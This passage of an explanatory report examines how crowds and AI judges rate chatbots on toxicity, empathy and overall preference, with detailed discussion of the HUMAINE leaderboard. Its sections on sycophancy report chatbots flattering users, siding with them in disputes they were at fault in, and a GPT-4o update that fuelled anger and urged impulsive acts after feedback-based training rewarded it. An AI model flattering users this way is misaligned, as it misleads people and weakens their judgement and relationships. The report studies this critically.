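| Majority verdict | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Share of all raters who object | 0% | 25% |
| Share of the minority group who object | 0% | 90% |
| Share of everyone else who object | 0% | 9% |

The mean rating can be the same whether everyone is mildly annoyed or a few people are seriously offended. The share of raters who object distinguishes the two cases, but it depends on who is in the crowd. If only five of the 100 raters belonged to the minority group and people reacted as before, the share would fall from 25% to about 13%. Results by group would stay the same on average but become much less certain, so they need dozens of raters per output or averages over many outputs.

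A toxicity leaderboard should therefore publish the share of raters who object, the results by group where there are enough raters, and the method used to provoke the models. A company could still apply a single threshold to these shares. One that blocks any answer to which a fifth of some group objects would block the veiled insult, and one that follows the majority would allow it. Neither company could apply its rule if it had only the mean of 2.0.

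## Can a crowd judge emotional intelligence?

A crowd can often tell whether a reply sounds warm, but a warm reply may not help the person receiving it. People tend to give high ratings to chatbots that flatter them or take their side, even when this leaves them less willing to make up after a quarrel.

Crowds have difficulty judging emotional intelligence partly because the term has three meanings. Psychologists use it for an ability, which they measure with tests that have right and wrong answers. It can also mean perceived empathy, or how understanding and caring a reply seems to a reader. The third meaning is benefit over time to the person using the chatbot. Crowd raters who score a chatbot's emotional intelligence are scoring perceived empathy, and a chatbot can do well on that without benefiting the person using it.

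### Tests with right answers

Language models do well on the ability tests. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five published tests ten times each to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies.

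In one test question, a colleague who is losing his job starts crying ten minutes before you have a meeting. Two of the five possible reactions are to listen to him and risk being late, or to offer to find time later in the week. The correct answer is based on a theory of conflict management. Other tests base their correct answers on expert opinion or on theories about which situations cause which emotions.

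The 25-point lead may overstate the models' ability. Many of the human test-takers were students, and the full question lists for three of the tests are online and may have been in the models' training data. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole lead, though, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests that people found about as difficult as the originals. The tests also don't measure whether a model can write a good reply to someone in distress, which is harder than picking the best of five reactions.

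### Chatbots and crisis volunteers

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions from an online forum with physicians' answers. Health professionals rated the chatbot's answers as better and more empathetic. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) points out that the chatbot's answers were also significantly longer.

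Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran four experiments with 556 Prolific participants in total. Participants read short descriptions of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. They scored both replies for compassion from 1 to 5 and chose the one that addressed the experience better. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from five people the research team picked from ten writers for their compassion. In the last two, the human replies came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis helpline. The table shows how much higher the AI replies scored for compassion.

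| Experiment and human writers | Participants | AI lead, authors hidden | AI lead, authors shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: selected writers | 54 | 0.58 | not tested |
| 2: selected writers | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3: crisis volunteers | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4: crisis volunteers | 58 | not tested | 0.50 |

The AI replies led by more when the experience was bad. In the first experiment, they led by 0.85 points for bad experiences and 0.32 for good ones.

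These results don't show that a chatbot consoles people better than a crisis volunteer. The volunteers had trained to help callers by telephone, where they can ask questions and hear the answers, but in these experiments they wrote a single reply to a stranger's paragraph. Participants rated the volunteers' replies no higher than those of the selected amateurs, so either the training made no difference in such short texts or the raters couldn't recognise the difference. The participants also didn't have the problems they were reading about, so they couldn't report whether a reply made them feel better.

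#### What an AI label changes

Labelling each reply as human or AI cut the AI lead by half or more in both experiments that tested this. Participants chose the AI reply 57% of the time instead of 68% in the second experiment, and 62% instead of 74% in the third. Because both replies were labelled, the change may have come as much from the human replies becoming more appealing as from the AI replies becoming less so.

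Ovsyannikova and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in which the participants themselves received the replies. AI replies generally made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. When the replies were labelled accurately, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

On a leaderboard of chatbots, the AI label probably lowers all the scores by similar amounts without changing the ranking. It matters more for claims that a chatbot is "more empathic than a doctor", which can depend on whether raters knew which was which. High ratings don't always lead people to choose AI. Participants in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* preferred to hear from a person.

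### Which parts of empathy do raters agree on?

"How empathic was this reply?" is a vague question, and researchers have tried to split it into narrower ones. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared how three experts, crowd workers and AI judges answered 21 such questions about 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The questions came from four existing or new rating schemes.

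The table shows agreement on eight of the questions, measured by weighted kappa. The first column of figures gives the median kappa for the three pairs of experts. The other two compare the experts' median rating with the crowd's and with the AI judge Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

| What raters judged | Among experts | Experts and crowd | Experts and AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
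| Explores the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Would make the person feel validated | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Would make the person feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

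Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. The crowd came closest to the experts on whether a reply expressed warmth, but hardly agreed with them on whether it would make the person feel cared for. These questions come from different rating schemes, which used different conversations and scales, and the crowd workers who judged warmth had an hour's training. Even so, the results suggest that a crowd can recognise kind words more easily than it can predict how they will make someone feel.

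Across all 21 questions, median agreement with the experts was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.60 for the AI judge. Median agreement among the experts themselves was 0.58, but this doesn't mean the AI judge outdid them, since a median of three ratings is easier to agree with than one expert's rating. The AI judge was also almost as bad as the crowd at noticing dismissive replies, which may be the failure that matters most to someone in distress.

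The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter said, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others thought it validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more or showed understanding. Averaging several crowd ratings did not close the gap with the experts.

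But the experts may not be the right standard. In one of the four collections, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies. On six questions, the crowd agreed with these people more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the people with the problems may both have been generous. Kappa can't rule this out, because the experts gave lower scores overall. A correlation would show whether the crowd could tell which replies had comforted people.

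Splitting empathy into parts also has limits. One scheme asks separately whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. On eight of its nine questions, the experts' ratings had a variance inflation factor above 10, which means that their ratings on the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation. Even experts were mostly giving the same score several times, either because of a halo effect or because the words mean nearly the same thing.

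The schemes also differ on what counts as good support. One includes practical advice as a form of support, while another marks unsolicited advice as a fault. A leaderboard that publishes an empathy score therefore needs to publish the exact questions raters answered.

### Benchmarks and their judges

Public benchmarks of emotional intelligence often use AI judges instead of crowds. In the third version of EQ-Bench, language models act in difficult role-plays and Claude Sonnet 3.7 compares their responses on eight criteria, including demonstrated empathy, depth of insight, and whether a reply validates or challenges the other person as the scene requires. A Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into one Elo score. The site also shows ratings from 0 to 10 for qualities such as warmth, compliance and moralising, but these don't count towards the score.

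*ESC-Judge* tests chatbots meant for emotional support. It generates fictional help-seekers with different problems and personalities. Two chatbots each hold a session with the same help-seeker, and an AI judge picks the one that showed better counselling skills. The judge's choices matched those of annotators with PhD-level training in 83% to 86% of cases, depending on the group of skills. This agreement supports using the judge in place of experts, but the benchmark can't show whether the support helps, because nobody with a real problem takes part.

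*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge their own conversations with language models. Eleven Americans had 200 conversations on assigned topics such as money, politics and friends. For each turn, they recorded what the model had done and what they would have wanted it to do, and they could mark changes in their mood. They also ranked three versions of the reply: the original, one the model wrote after seeing their preferences, and one they wrote themselves. The study then tested how well eleven newer models could predict these answers from the conversations.

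Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* reports that all 11 models predicted what a reply had done better than what the person wanted, by 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points. Overall scores ranged only from 50.1 to 54.3 out of 100, but the models had different strengths. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies a person would prefer (64.6% correct, compared with 50% for guessing) but worst at predicting which features the person had wanted. Mistral Large was best at predicting wanted features but got only 51.7% of the preferences right.

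Five models ranked the three replies in the opposite order to the participants' more often than not. This may partly come from models favoring machine-written prose, since one of the three replies was the participant's own and people may well have liked that one best. Eleven participants are also too few to show what people in general want. For example, models tracked emotions 35% less accurately for participants who reported a mental health diagnosis, but only five participants reported one. AttuneBench mainly tests whether a model can predict someone's reactions, which is closer to the first meaning of emotional intelligence than to the third.

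### Flattery earns high marks

The greatest threat to the validity of crowd ratings of emotional intelligence is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Researchers often measure perceived support by asking people whether a chatbot made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. A chatbot that always takes the user's side should score well on at least "validated" and "affirmed", even if the raters are careful and honest.

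Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had said yes. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average.

They then tested how people react. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves as the poster in such a dispute and read an AI reply that either defended or criticised them. In another, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower average answers were with the sycophantic version.

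| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +62% | +25% |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |
| Would use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

Participants rated the sycophantic version higher and trusted it more. They also called it objective or unbiased about as often as they did the critical version, which suggests many didn't notice it was taking their side.

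For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think participants should have apologised. No outsider had judged the real disputes, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The chatbot that always defended people was also compared only with one that always blamed them, and people might have liked an impartial chatbot just as well.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one and one that challenged what people said. The neutral chatbot presented several points of view, and a second pass removed any remaining words of approval. After 500 participants talked briefly to all three about a personal problem, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These participants were more likely than the others to say that their chosen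 chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

More flattery does not always bring higher ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's default behaviour with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On a benchmark in which a simulated user keeps pushing a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy or improve an email.

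Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on another benchmark. The study had about 50 people per version in each task, so it could have missed modest differences. Participants never saw the benchmark, so they had little chance to learn how easily the sycophantic versions gave up correct answers. Crowd raters often see how a chatbot treats them but not how it would behave if they were wrong.

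*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated models from several developers for flattery and agreement, using the same 60 opening messages, and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after user ratings had made the update look like an improvement. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

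Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

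The checks before release failed in a similar way. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this. It released the model because of the positive user signals, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

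A thumbs-up is an overall verdict, but adding a separate rating for warmth or empathy would probably have made the update look even better. To catch the problem, OpenAI would have needed to ask about flattery itself or measure how the conversations affected people. The company later said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let testers' doubts block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

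Training models to be warm can cause similar problems. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained on answers rewritten to be more caring became less reliable and more sycophantic, even though the rewriting instructions were to preserve every fact.

### Possible remedies

#### Asking someone else

The person in the conversation knows best whether a reply was comforting, but is also the one being flattered. Onlookers have less at stake, though they may still prefer flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who read about someone else's dispute preferred the sycophantic replies by the same 9% as people who discussed their own. However, the readers were told to imagine themselves as the person who posted the dispute, so they may have taken that person's side.

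The Reddit community was also a crowd of onlookers, and it readily told posters that they were wrong, but its members were judging the dispute, not the chatbot's reply. Researchers could have one group of raters decide who was at fault before anyone sees a reply. A second group could rate the replies for warmth, and the researchers could then check how often each chatbot defended people the first group had blamed.

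#### Asking separate questions

Asking about warmth and advice separately does help. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, then rated four kinds of support. The sycophantic version scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on recognising the person's strengths. On practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and not statistically significant. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants had rated the sycophantic version higher when asked a general question about quality.

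But asking people about advice doesn't make them notice when it is bad. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed conversations from a longer experiment and found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Two chatbots may get equally good marks for advice even though one gives worse advice. Someone with relevant knowledge, such as a counsellor, would need to rate the quality of the advice.

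Raters can recognise sycophancy when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than ones designed not to be. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating from the sycophantic group would be higher than a random rating from the other group about 95% of the time. Everyday differences between commercial chatbots are probably much smaller and harder to spot.

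The scale divides sycophancy into obsequiousness, excitement and uncritical agreement. People who found a chatbot obsequious tended to trust it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), while those who found it excited tended to trust it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust (−0.01 and 0.02). People may therefore object to grovelling but not mark a chatbot down for agreeing with everything they say, so a leaderboard should have a separate question about uncritical agreement.

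Warning raters is a weaker remedy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot without changing how it affected them. A lower rating after a warning is therefore not evidence that the chatbot did less harm.

#### Asking again later

Measuring benefit over time requires a follow-up. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the results may not apply to someone who is grieving and mainly needs comfort.

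After each conversation, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one, and they said the conversation was more helpful and made them feel better. A leaderboard using these ratings would have put the sycophantic chatbot first. Over the three weeks, however, it did no more for people's emotional well-being than the other two. Its users spent just as much time with other people, but were slightly less satisfied with their contact with friends, family and others (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group).

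The harm was small and needs confirmation, because satisfaction with social contact was an exploratory measure and three of the four main outcomes showed no clear difference between the groups. The groups did differ on the fourth. People with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The lack of a lasting benefit is better supported than the harm, and it is enough to show that ratings given right after a conversation are a poor substitute for a follow-up.

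Follow-ups need too many participants for routine use. The difference in social satisfaction was 0.20 standard deviations, and researchers need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size at the 5% significance level. Testing 20 chatbots would take nearly 8,000 people for three weeks. Leaderboard operators could run such a trial on two or three widely used models and collect ordinary crowd ratings for the rest, provided they label those ratings "perceived empathy".

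## What did a large crowd leaderboard with separate dimensions find?

HUMAINE's participants clearly preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, but the ranking of the models below it varied with the question and the participants' age. On trust, ethics and safety, participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons. The leaderboard is good evidence of which chatbots people in the United States and Britain like talking to, but much weaker evidence of which are accurate or safe.

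### How the study worked

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people through Prolific. Prolific employs the researchers and benefits if recruited samples look better than open voting. They set quotas for 22 groups, each combining a country with an age range, an ethnicity or a political allegiance, such as Americans aged 18 to 34 or British supporters of the Green Party. One person could belong to several groups.

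Participants chose their own topic and typed into a single box, which sent every message to two anonymous models. After at least three turns (the median was six), they picked model A, model B or a tie on each of the pilot's four dimensions: task performance; communication style; interaction fluidity; and trust, ethics and safety. In a fifth question, they picked the overall winner. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour, so five judgments on one pair of models cost about £2.25 before fees. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly. Those who got three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample, had to leave the study.

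Sending both models identical messages keeps the two conversations from diverging, but a follow-up may suit only one of them. If model A has listed three recipes and the participant asks for the second one, model B has to respond to a request that may not refer to anything in its own conversation.

The study collected 119,890 verdicts, five for each of about 24,000 comparisons. The 28 models took part in an average of about 1,700 comparisons each. An algorithm chose the pairs and favoured models of similar strength, because the results of those comparisons are the hardest to predict.

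### From votes to scores

Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties and for differences between groups of raters. The chances of the three possible results are in proportion to three numbers:

A wins: e^h

tie: v

B wins: e^−h

Here h is A's lead over B for a particular rater, and v is how readily people call a tie on that dimension. Dividing each of the three numbers by their sum gives the probability of that outcome.

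The lead, h, combines the difference between the two models' baseline strengths with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Suppose A's baseline is 0.2 higher than B's, and A gains 0.15 on B among people of the rater's age, gains 0.05 among people of the rater's ethnicity and loses 0.03 among supporters of the rater's party. The adjustments add up to 0.17. The statistical model multiplies this total by 0.58 (1 divided by the square root of 3) to keep three adjustments together on the same scale as one. This gives about 0.1, which is added to the baseline difference of 0.2, so h is about 0.3.

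When two models are equally strong, h is 0 and the tie rate is v / (2 + v), so a tie rate of 65% requires a v of 3.71 and one of 10% requires 0.22. The table shows what a lead of 0.3 produces in each case.

| Result for the better model | Equal models tie 65% of the time | Equal models tie 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 23% | 58% |
| Ties | 64% | 10% |
| Loses | 13% | 32% |
| Points per comparison | 0.55 | 0.63 |

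A win earns one point and a tie half a point, so frequent ties bring models' scores closer together. Scores for trust will therefore be close even if models differ in trustworthiness as much as they do overall.

Among votes that pick a side, the better model gets 65% in both the trust and overall columns, so it can still be identified despite the ties. But 1,000 comparisons yield only about 360 such votes on trust, compared with about 900 overall. A trust ranking therefore needs about two and a half times as many comparisons to be as precise as the overall ranking.

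The statistical model keeps group adjustments small unless groups differ consistently, so a few odd votes can't reshuffle a group's ranking. The researchers then average each AI model's adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the census population. This corrects for a sample with too many young people, for example, but not for any differences between people over 55 who take paid online studies and other people over 55.

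A model's final score is its expected total points from one comparison with each of the 27 other models. The average score is 13.5.

### Which models led on which dimensions

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall. That figure measures how certain its top rank is, given the votes and the statistical model's assumptions, not the share of people who preferred it. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 came second. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked next, close to xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

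Some models ranked very differently across dimensions. Grok 3 ranked second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and interaction fluidity. Magistral Medium ranked second on interaction fluidity, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust, though its trust rank is uncertain because so few votes on that dimension favored either model. A single overall rank would have hidden these differences.

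The paper is inconsistent about which model ranks first on communication style. Its results section puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first on every dimension, but its discussion puts DeepSeek V3 first on communication style. Other accounts of the leaderboard support the discussion. VentureBeat's December 2025 article *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* reports that the new Gemini 3 Pro led on three dimensions but ranked below DeepSeek V3 on communication style.

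Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on trust is doubtful too. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), the post that launched the leaderboard, gave Grok 3 a small lead there, and VentureBeat reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had held first place on trust only 16% of the time. (The 69% in VentureBeat's headline is likewise how often Gemini 3 Pro ranked first, and not the share of people who trusted it.)

These accounts cover slightly different sets of models and votes, so we can't be certain from them which statement in the paper is wrong. Refitting the statistical model to the released votes would resolve this. Until someone does, the safest reading is that Gemini 2.5 Pro won overall but didn't have a secure lead on every dimension.

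### One impression or four judgements?

A later analysis suggests that much of what participants recorded was a general preference. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on data up to June 2026, finds that a single factor explains 65% of the variation in the five answers. A correlation of roughly 0.6 between every pair of answers would give a similar figure. Prolific calls this a halo effect, but the answers may also correlate because better models do better on everything.

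The remaining variation contains some real distinctions. Prolific sorted 48,864 votes with an overall winner by how the four dimensions related to that choice:

- In about 42%, nearly every dimension favoured the winner, with at most one tie.
- In about 41%, some dimensions favoured the winner and the rest were ties.
- In about 17%, the participant gave at least one dimension to the model that lost overall.

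These contradictions look like people accepting a trade-off, although careless clicking could produce some of them. They fit what participants wrote in their comments, and people who made them were slightly less willing to use the winner again. Their average willingness was 4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.52 when nearly everything favoured the winner.

The 42% are harder to interpret, because someone who clicks straight down the form produces the same pattern as someone who thinks one model is better at everything. Participants who made several comparisons repeated their own pattern 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. Prolific interprets this as a personal style of judging, but habitual careless clicking would also produce repeated patterns.

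Prolific also tried to predict the overall winner from the conversations alone, but its predictions were correct at most about 66% of the time. Its report suggests that this ceiling is connected to the 65% figure. The similarity is weak evidence of a connection, because the 65% is a share of variation, while the 66% is a share of correct guesses, and random guessing would get 50%. The ceiling might also reflect people's own inconsistency. Prolific has not yet run a study in which people repeat their judgements, so nobody knows how reliable one participant's verdict is.

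### What do the ties on trust mean?

The launch post offers two explanations for the ties on trust, ethics and safety. The leading models may be similarly safe, or the question may not have applied to many of the conversations. In their paper, Petrova and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and recommend scenarios designed to raise these issues.

The conversation topics partly support that view. GPT-4.1 classified 71.5% of the conversations as requests for information, and sports, technology and cooking were among the most common subjects. A chat about football, for example, rarely gives either model a chance to behave unethically. The form also had no option for "this did not come up", so participants who thought the question irrelevant had to choose a tie or guess.

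But the dimension covers reliability as well as ethics, and reliability matters in every request for information, even one for a football score. Participants may have called a tie because they couldn't tell which answer was more reliable, especially if they didn't look anything up. Petrova and colleagues come close to this explanation in a summary of the paper, writing that people find it much harder to say which model they trust than which one won.

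The overall tie rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose trust never comes up in 60% of conversations, and everyone calls a tie in those. In the other 40%, equal models tie only 12.5% of the time, so their overall tie rate is again 65%. If one model has a lead of 0.3 when trust does come up, it will win 23% of all comparisons, tie 65% and lose 12%, almost exactly as in the first column of the table. Yet in the conversations where trust matters, it will win 57% and lose 31%. That difference could be important to a person with a medical question, but the models would look nearly equal on the leaderboard.

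Some evidence suggests that people use the trust question when trust matters to the subject. In Prolific's later analysis, votes that favored the overall loser on trust were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. Comparing tie rates by topic would be a stronger test. If ties were just as common in conversations about medicine as in others, the irrelevance of trust to the subject could not be the main explanation.

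The models may still differ in safety because, as with toxicity, ordinary conversations rarely provoke the behaviour that would reveal a difference. Prolific now also tests these matters separately. Its *Leaderboards* lists an alignment evaluation with 904 multi-turn scenarios that put models under pressure, for example through conflicting instructions. It also lists a health evaluation in which practising clinicians check advice that the public has judged. The clinicians can catch dangerous advice that a participant found reassuring, which more public votes might never reveal.

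### Age, ethnicity and politics

Age changed the rankings more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and came first among them in both countries.

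Single ranks like these are imprecise. Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model. A win rate based on 160 comparisons has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and many models in the middle of the table differ by less than that. The statistical model reduces this noise by using the other groups' votes. Noise should affect all three characteristics, though, so it probably doesn't explain why the shift for age was about twice as large as the shifts for the other two.

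The cause of the age difference is less clear. Participants chose their own topics, and older people may have asked about different things. If one model is better at health questions and older people ask more of them, that model will rank higher with older people even if everyone has the same tastes. Prolific listed the link between topics and demographics as a subject for later work. Assigning the same topics to every age group would help separate the effect of topic from the effect of taste.

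Older participants also declared more ties, with the overall rate rising from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. On task performance the rate rose from 32% to 39%, while on communication style it stayed between 17% and 20% in every age group. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a chatbot should accomplish. Older people may also have been more willing to admit they saw no difference.

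#### Can demographics matter if they explain only 1%?

In its June 2026 report, Prolific writes that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. This need not conflict with the paper, because a characteristic that barely helps predict one person's vote can still change a group's ranking. Suppose 53% of younger people and 47% of older people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B. The two groups rank the chatbots in opposite order, but if the groups are the same size, age explains less than half a percent of the variation in votes.

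The 1% figure also covers only how much people wrote in optional comments, which Prolific used as a measure of engagement. A separate test found almost no relation between demographics and the three patterns of answering described above. Neither result measures which model people choose, and the same report shows that this differs between countries. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three or four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models rank three or four places higher in the UK.

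#### What adding up the groups can miss

The statistical model adds separate adjustments for a person's age, ethnicity and politics, so age has the same effect on a Democrat's predicted preferences as on a Republican's. Suppose young Democrats and older Republicans prefer chatbot A, while older Democrats and young Republicans prefer chatbot B by the same margin. If the four groups are the same size, each age group and each party will be evenly split. The statistical model will then show no demographic difference, even though each of the four groups has a clear favourite.

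Petrova and colleagues looked for such interactions in the tie rates. For each combination of two characteristics, they predicted a tie rate by adding the separate effects, then calculated how much of the variation between combinations this left unexplained. In the US, the unexplained share was 7% for age and politics and about 41% for each of the pairs involving ethnicity. In the UK, it was between 29% and 50%.

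These are large shares of small differences. In the US, the largest gap between a predicted and an actual tie rate was 2.0 percentage points. The smallest American combination had about 170 observations, and with that many, chance alone would typically throw off a tie rate of around 11% by 2.4 points. The largest British gap was 8.5 points, but some British combinations were tiny, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, who had only 26 observations and whose tie rate would typically be off by about six points. Much of the apparent interaction may therefore be noise.

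Tie rates are also a poor way to look for differences in preference. In the invented example, all four groups could call a tie equally often while disagreeing about which chatbot was better, and the researchers' check would again find no interaction. A better test would add interactions to the statistical model and see whether it predicted new votes more accurately. There was enough data to do this for pairs of characteristics, with a median of 400 to 650 observations per combination. Combinations of all three had a median of only 105, and Petrova and colleagues kept the simpler model partly to avoid fitting noise.

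### What has changed since the paper

By July 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 54 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had lost first place. Newer Google models held the top three places, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was fourth (Bhatia, 2026, *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*). In Prolific's June data, the leading models did reasonably well on all four dimensions without coming first on any. The exception was Claude Fable 5, which ranked first on interaction fluidity but tenth on task performance.

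OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models entered the leaderboard in July, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Terra, had an unusually uneven profile. It ranked 14th on task performance, 19th on trust, 23rd on interaction fluidity and 29th on communication style. It ranked 27th overall, close to its rank on communication style. According to Bhatia, this is because both models in a comparison can handle most everyday requests, so about four in ten votes on task performance are ties and the overall choice depends more on how the conversation feels.

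Terra's 199 direct comparisons with its sibling model Sol also show that participants separated the dimensions. Among those who preferred one model, 74% chose Terra for task performance and 61% for communication style. The two figures would have been closer if participants had judged by a general impression. The ranks are approximate because each new model had only about 1,100 comparisons. Bhatia places Terra somewhere in the twenties.

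Communication style has not simply become a reward for long or flattering answers. For the June report, Prolific had an AI judge score each model's side of 49,383 comparisons for length, sycophancy and how well the model achieved the user's goal. Prolific then estimated how each quality affected the overall vote, adjusting for the two models' general strength. When one model led the other by a standard deviation in sycophancy, an otherwise even match became about 53 to 47 in its favour. The same lead in achieving the goal made it about 56 to 44. Longer answers won slightly less often, whereas crowd raters in Wu and Aji's experiment favoured them.

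This is encouraging, but the AI judge's score for achieving a goal doesn't measure factual accuracy. A confident answer with a wrong date could seem to both the judge and the participant to have met the user's goal. Because flattery still brings some extra votes, a developer who trained a model on HUMAINE's overall winner would also reward flattery.

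## How do separate ratings compare with single-score leaderboards?

Asking people to vote for the better of two answers is a cheap way to find out which chatbot they prefer, and most voters do pick one. But the votes reveal little about why voters prefer one answer to the other. Arena, the largest leaderboard built on such votes, has begun to publish other measures too, including one for factual accuracy. It uses software to measure accuracy, because checking claims by hand is slow and voters may not do it.

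### Arena in late 2026

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena, became a company, and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The site then reveals which models wrote the answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if cast while the models are anonymous, and people may vote as often as they like.

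*Chatbot Arena*, the 2024 paper by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues that introduced the site, reported 240,000 votes. By June 2026, Arena had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and ten million monthly users. There is only about one vote for every nine conversations, partly because visitors can also chat with a single model without voting. The site ranks models separately for text, web search, documents, web development, pictures, video and work as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools).

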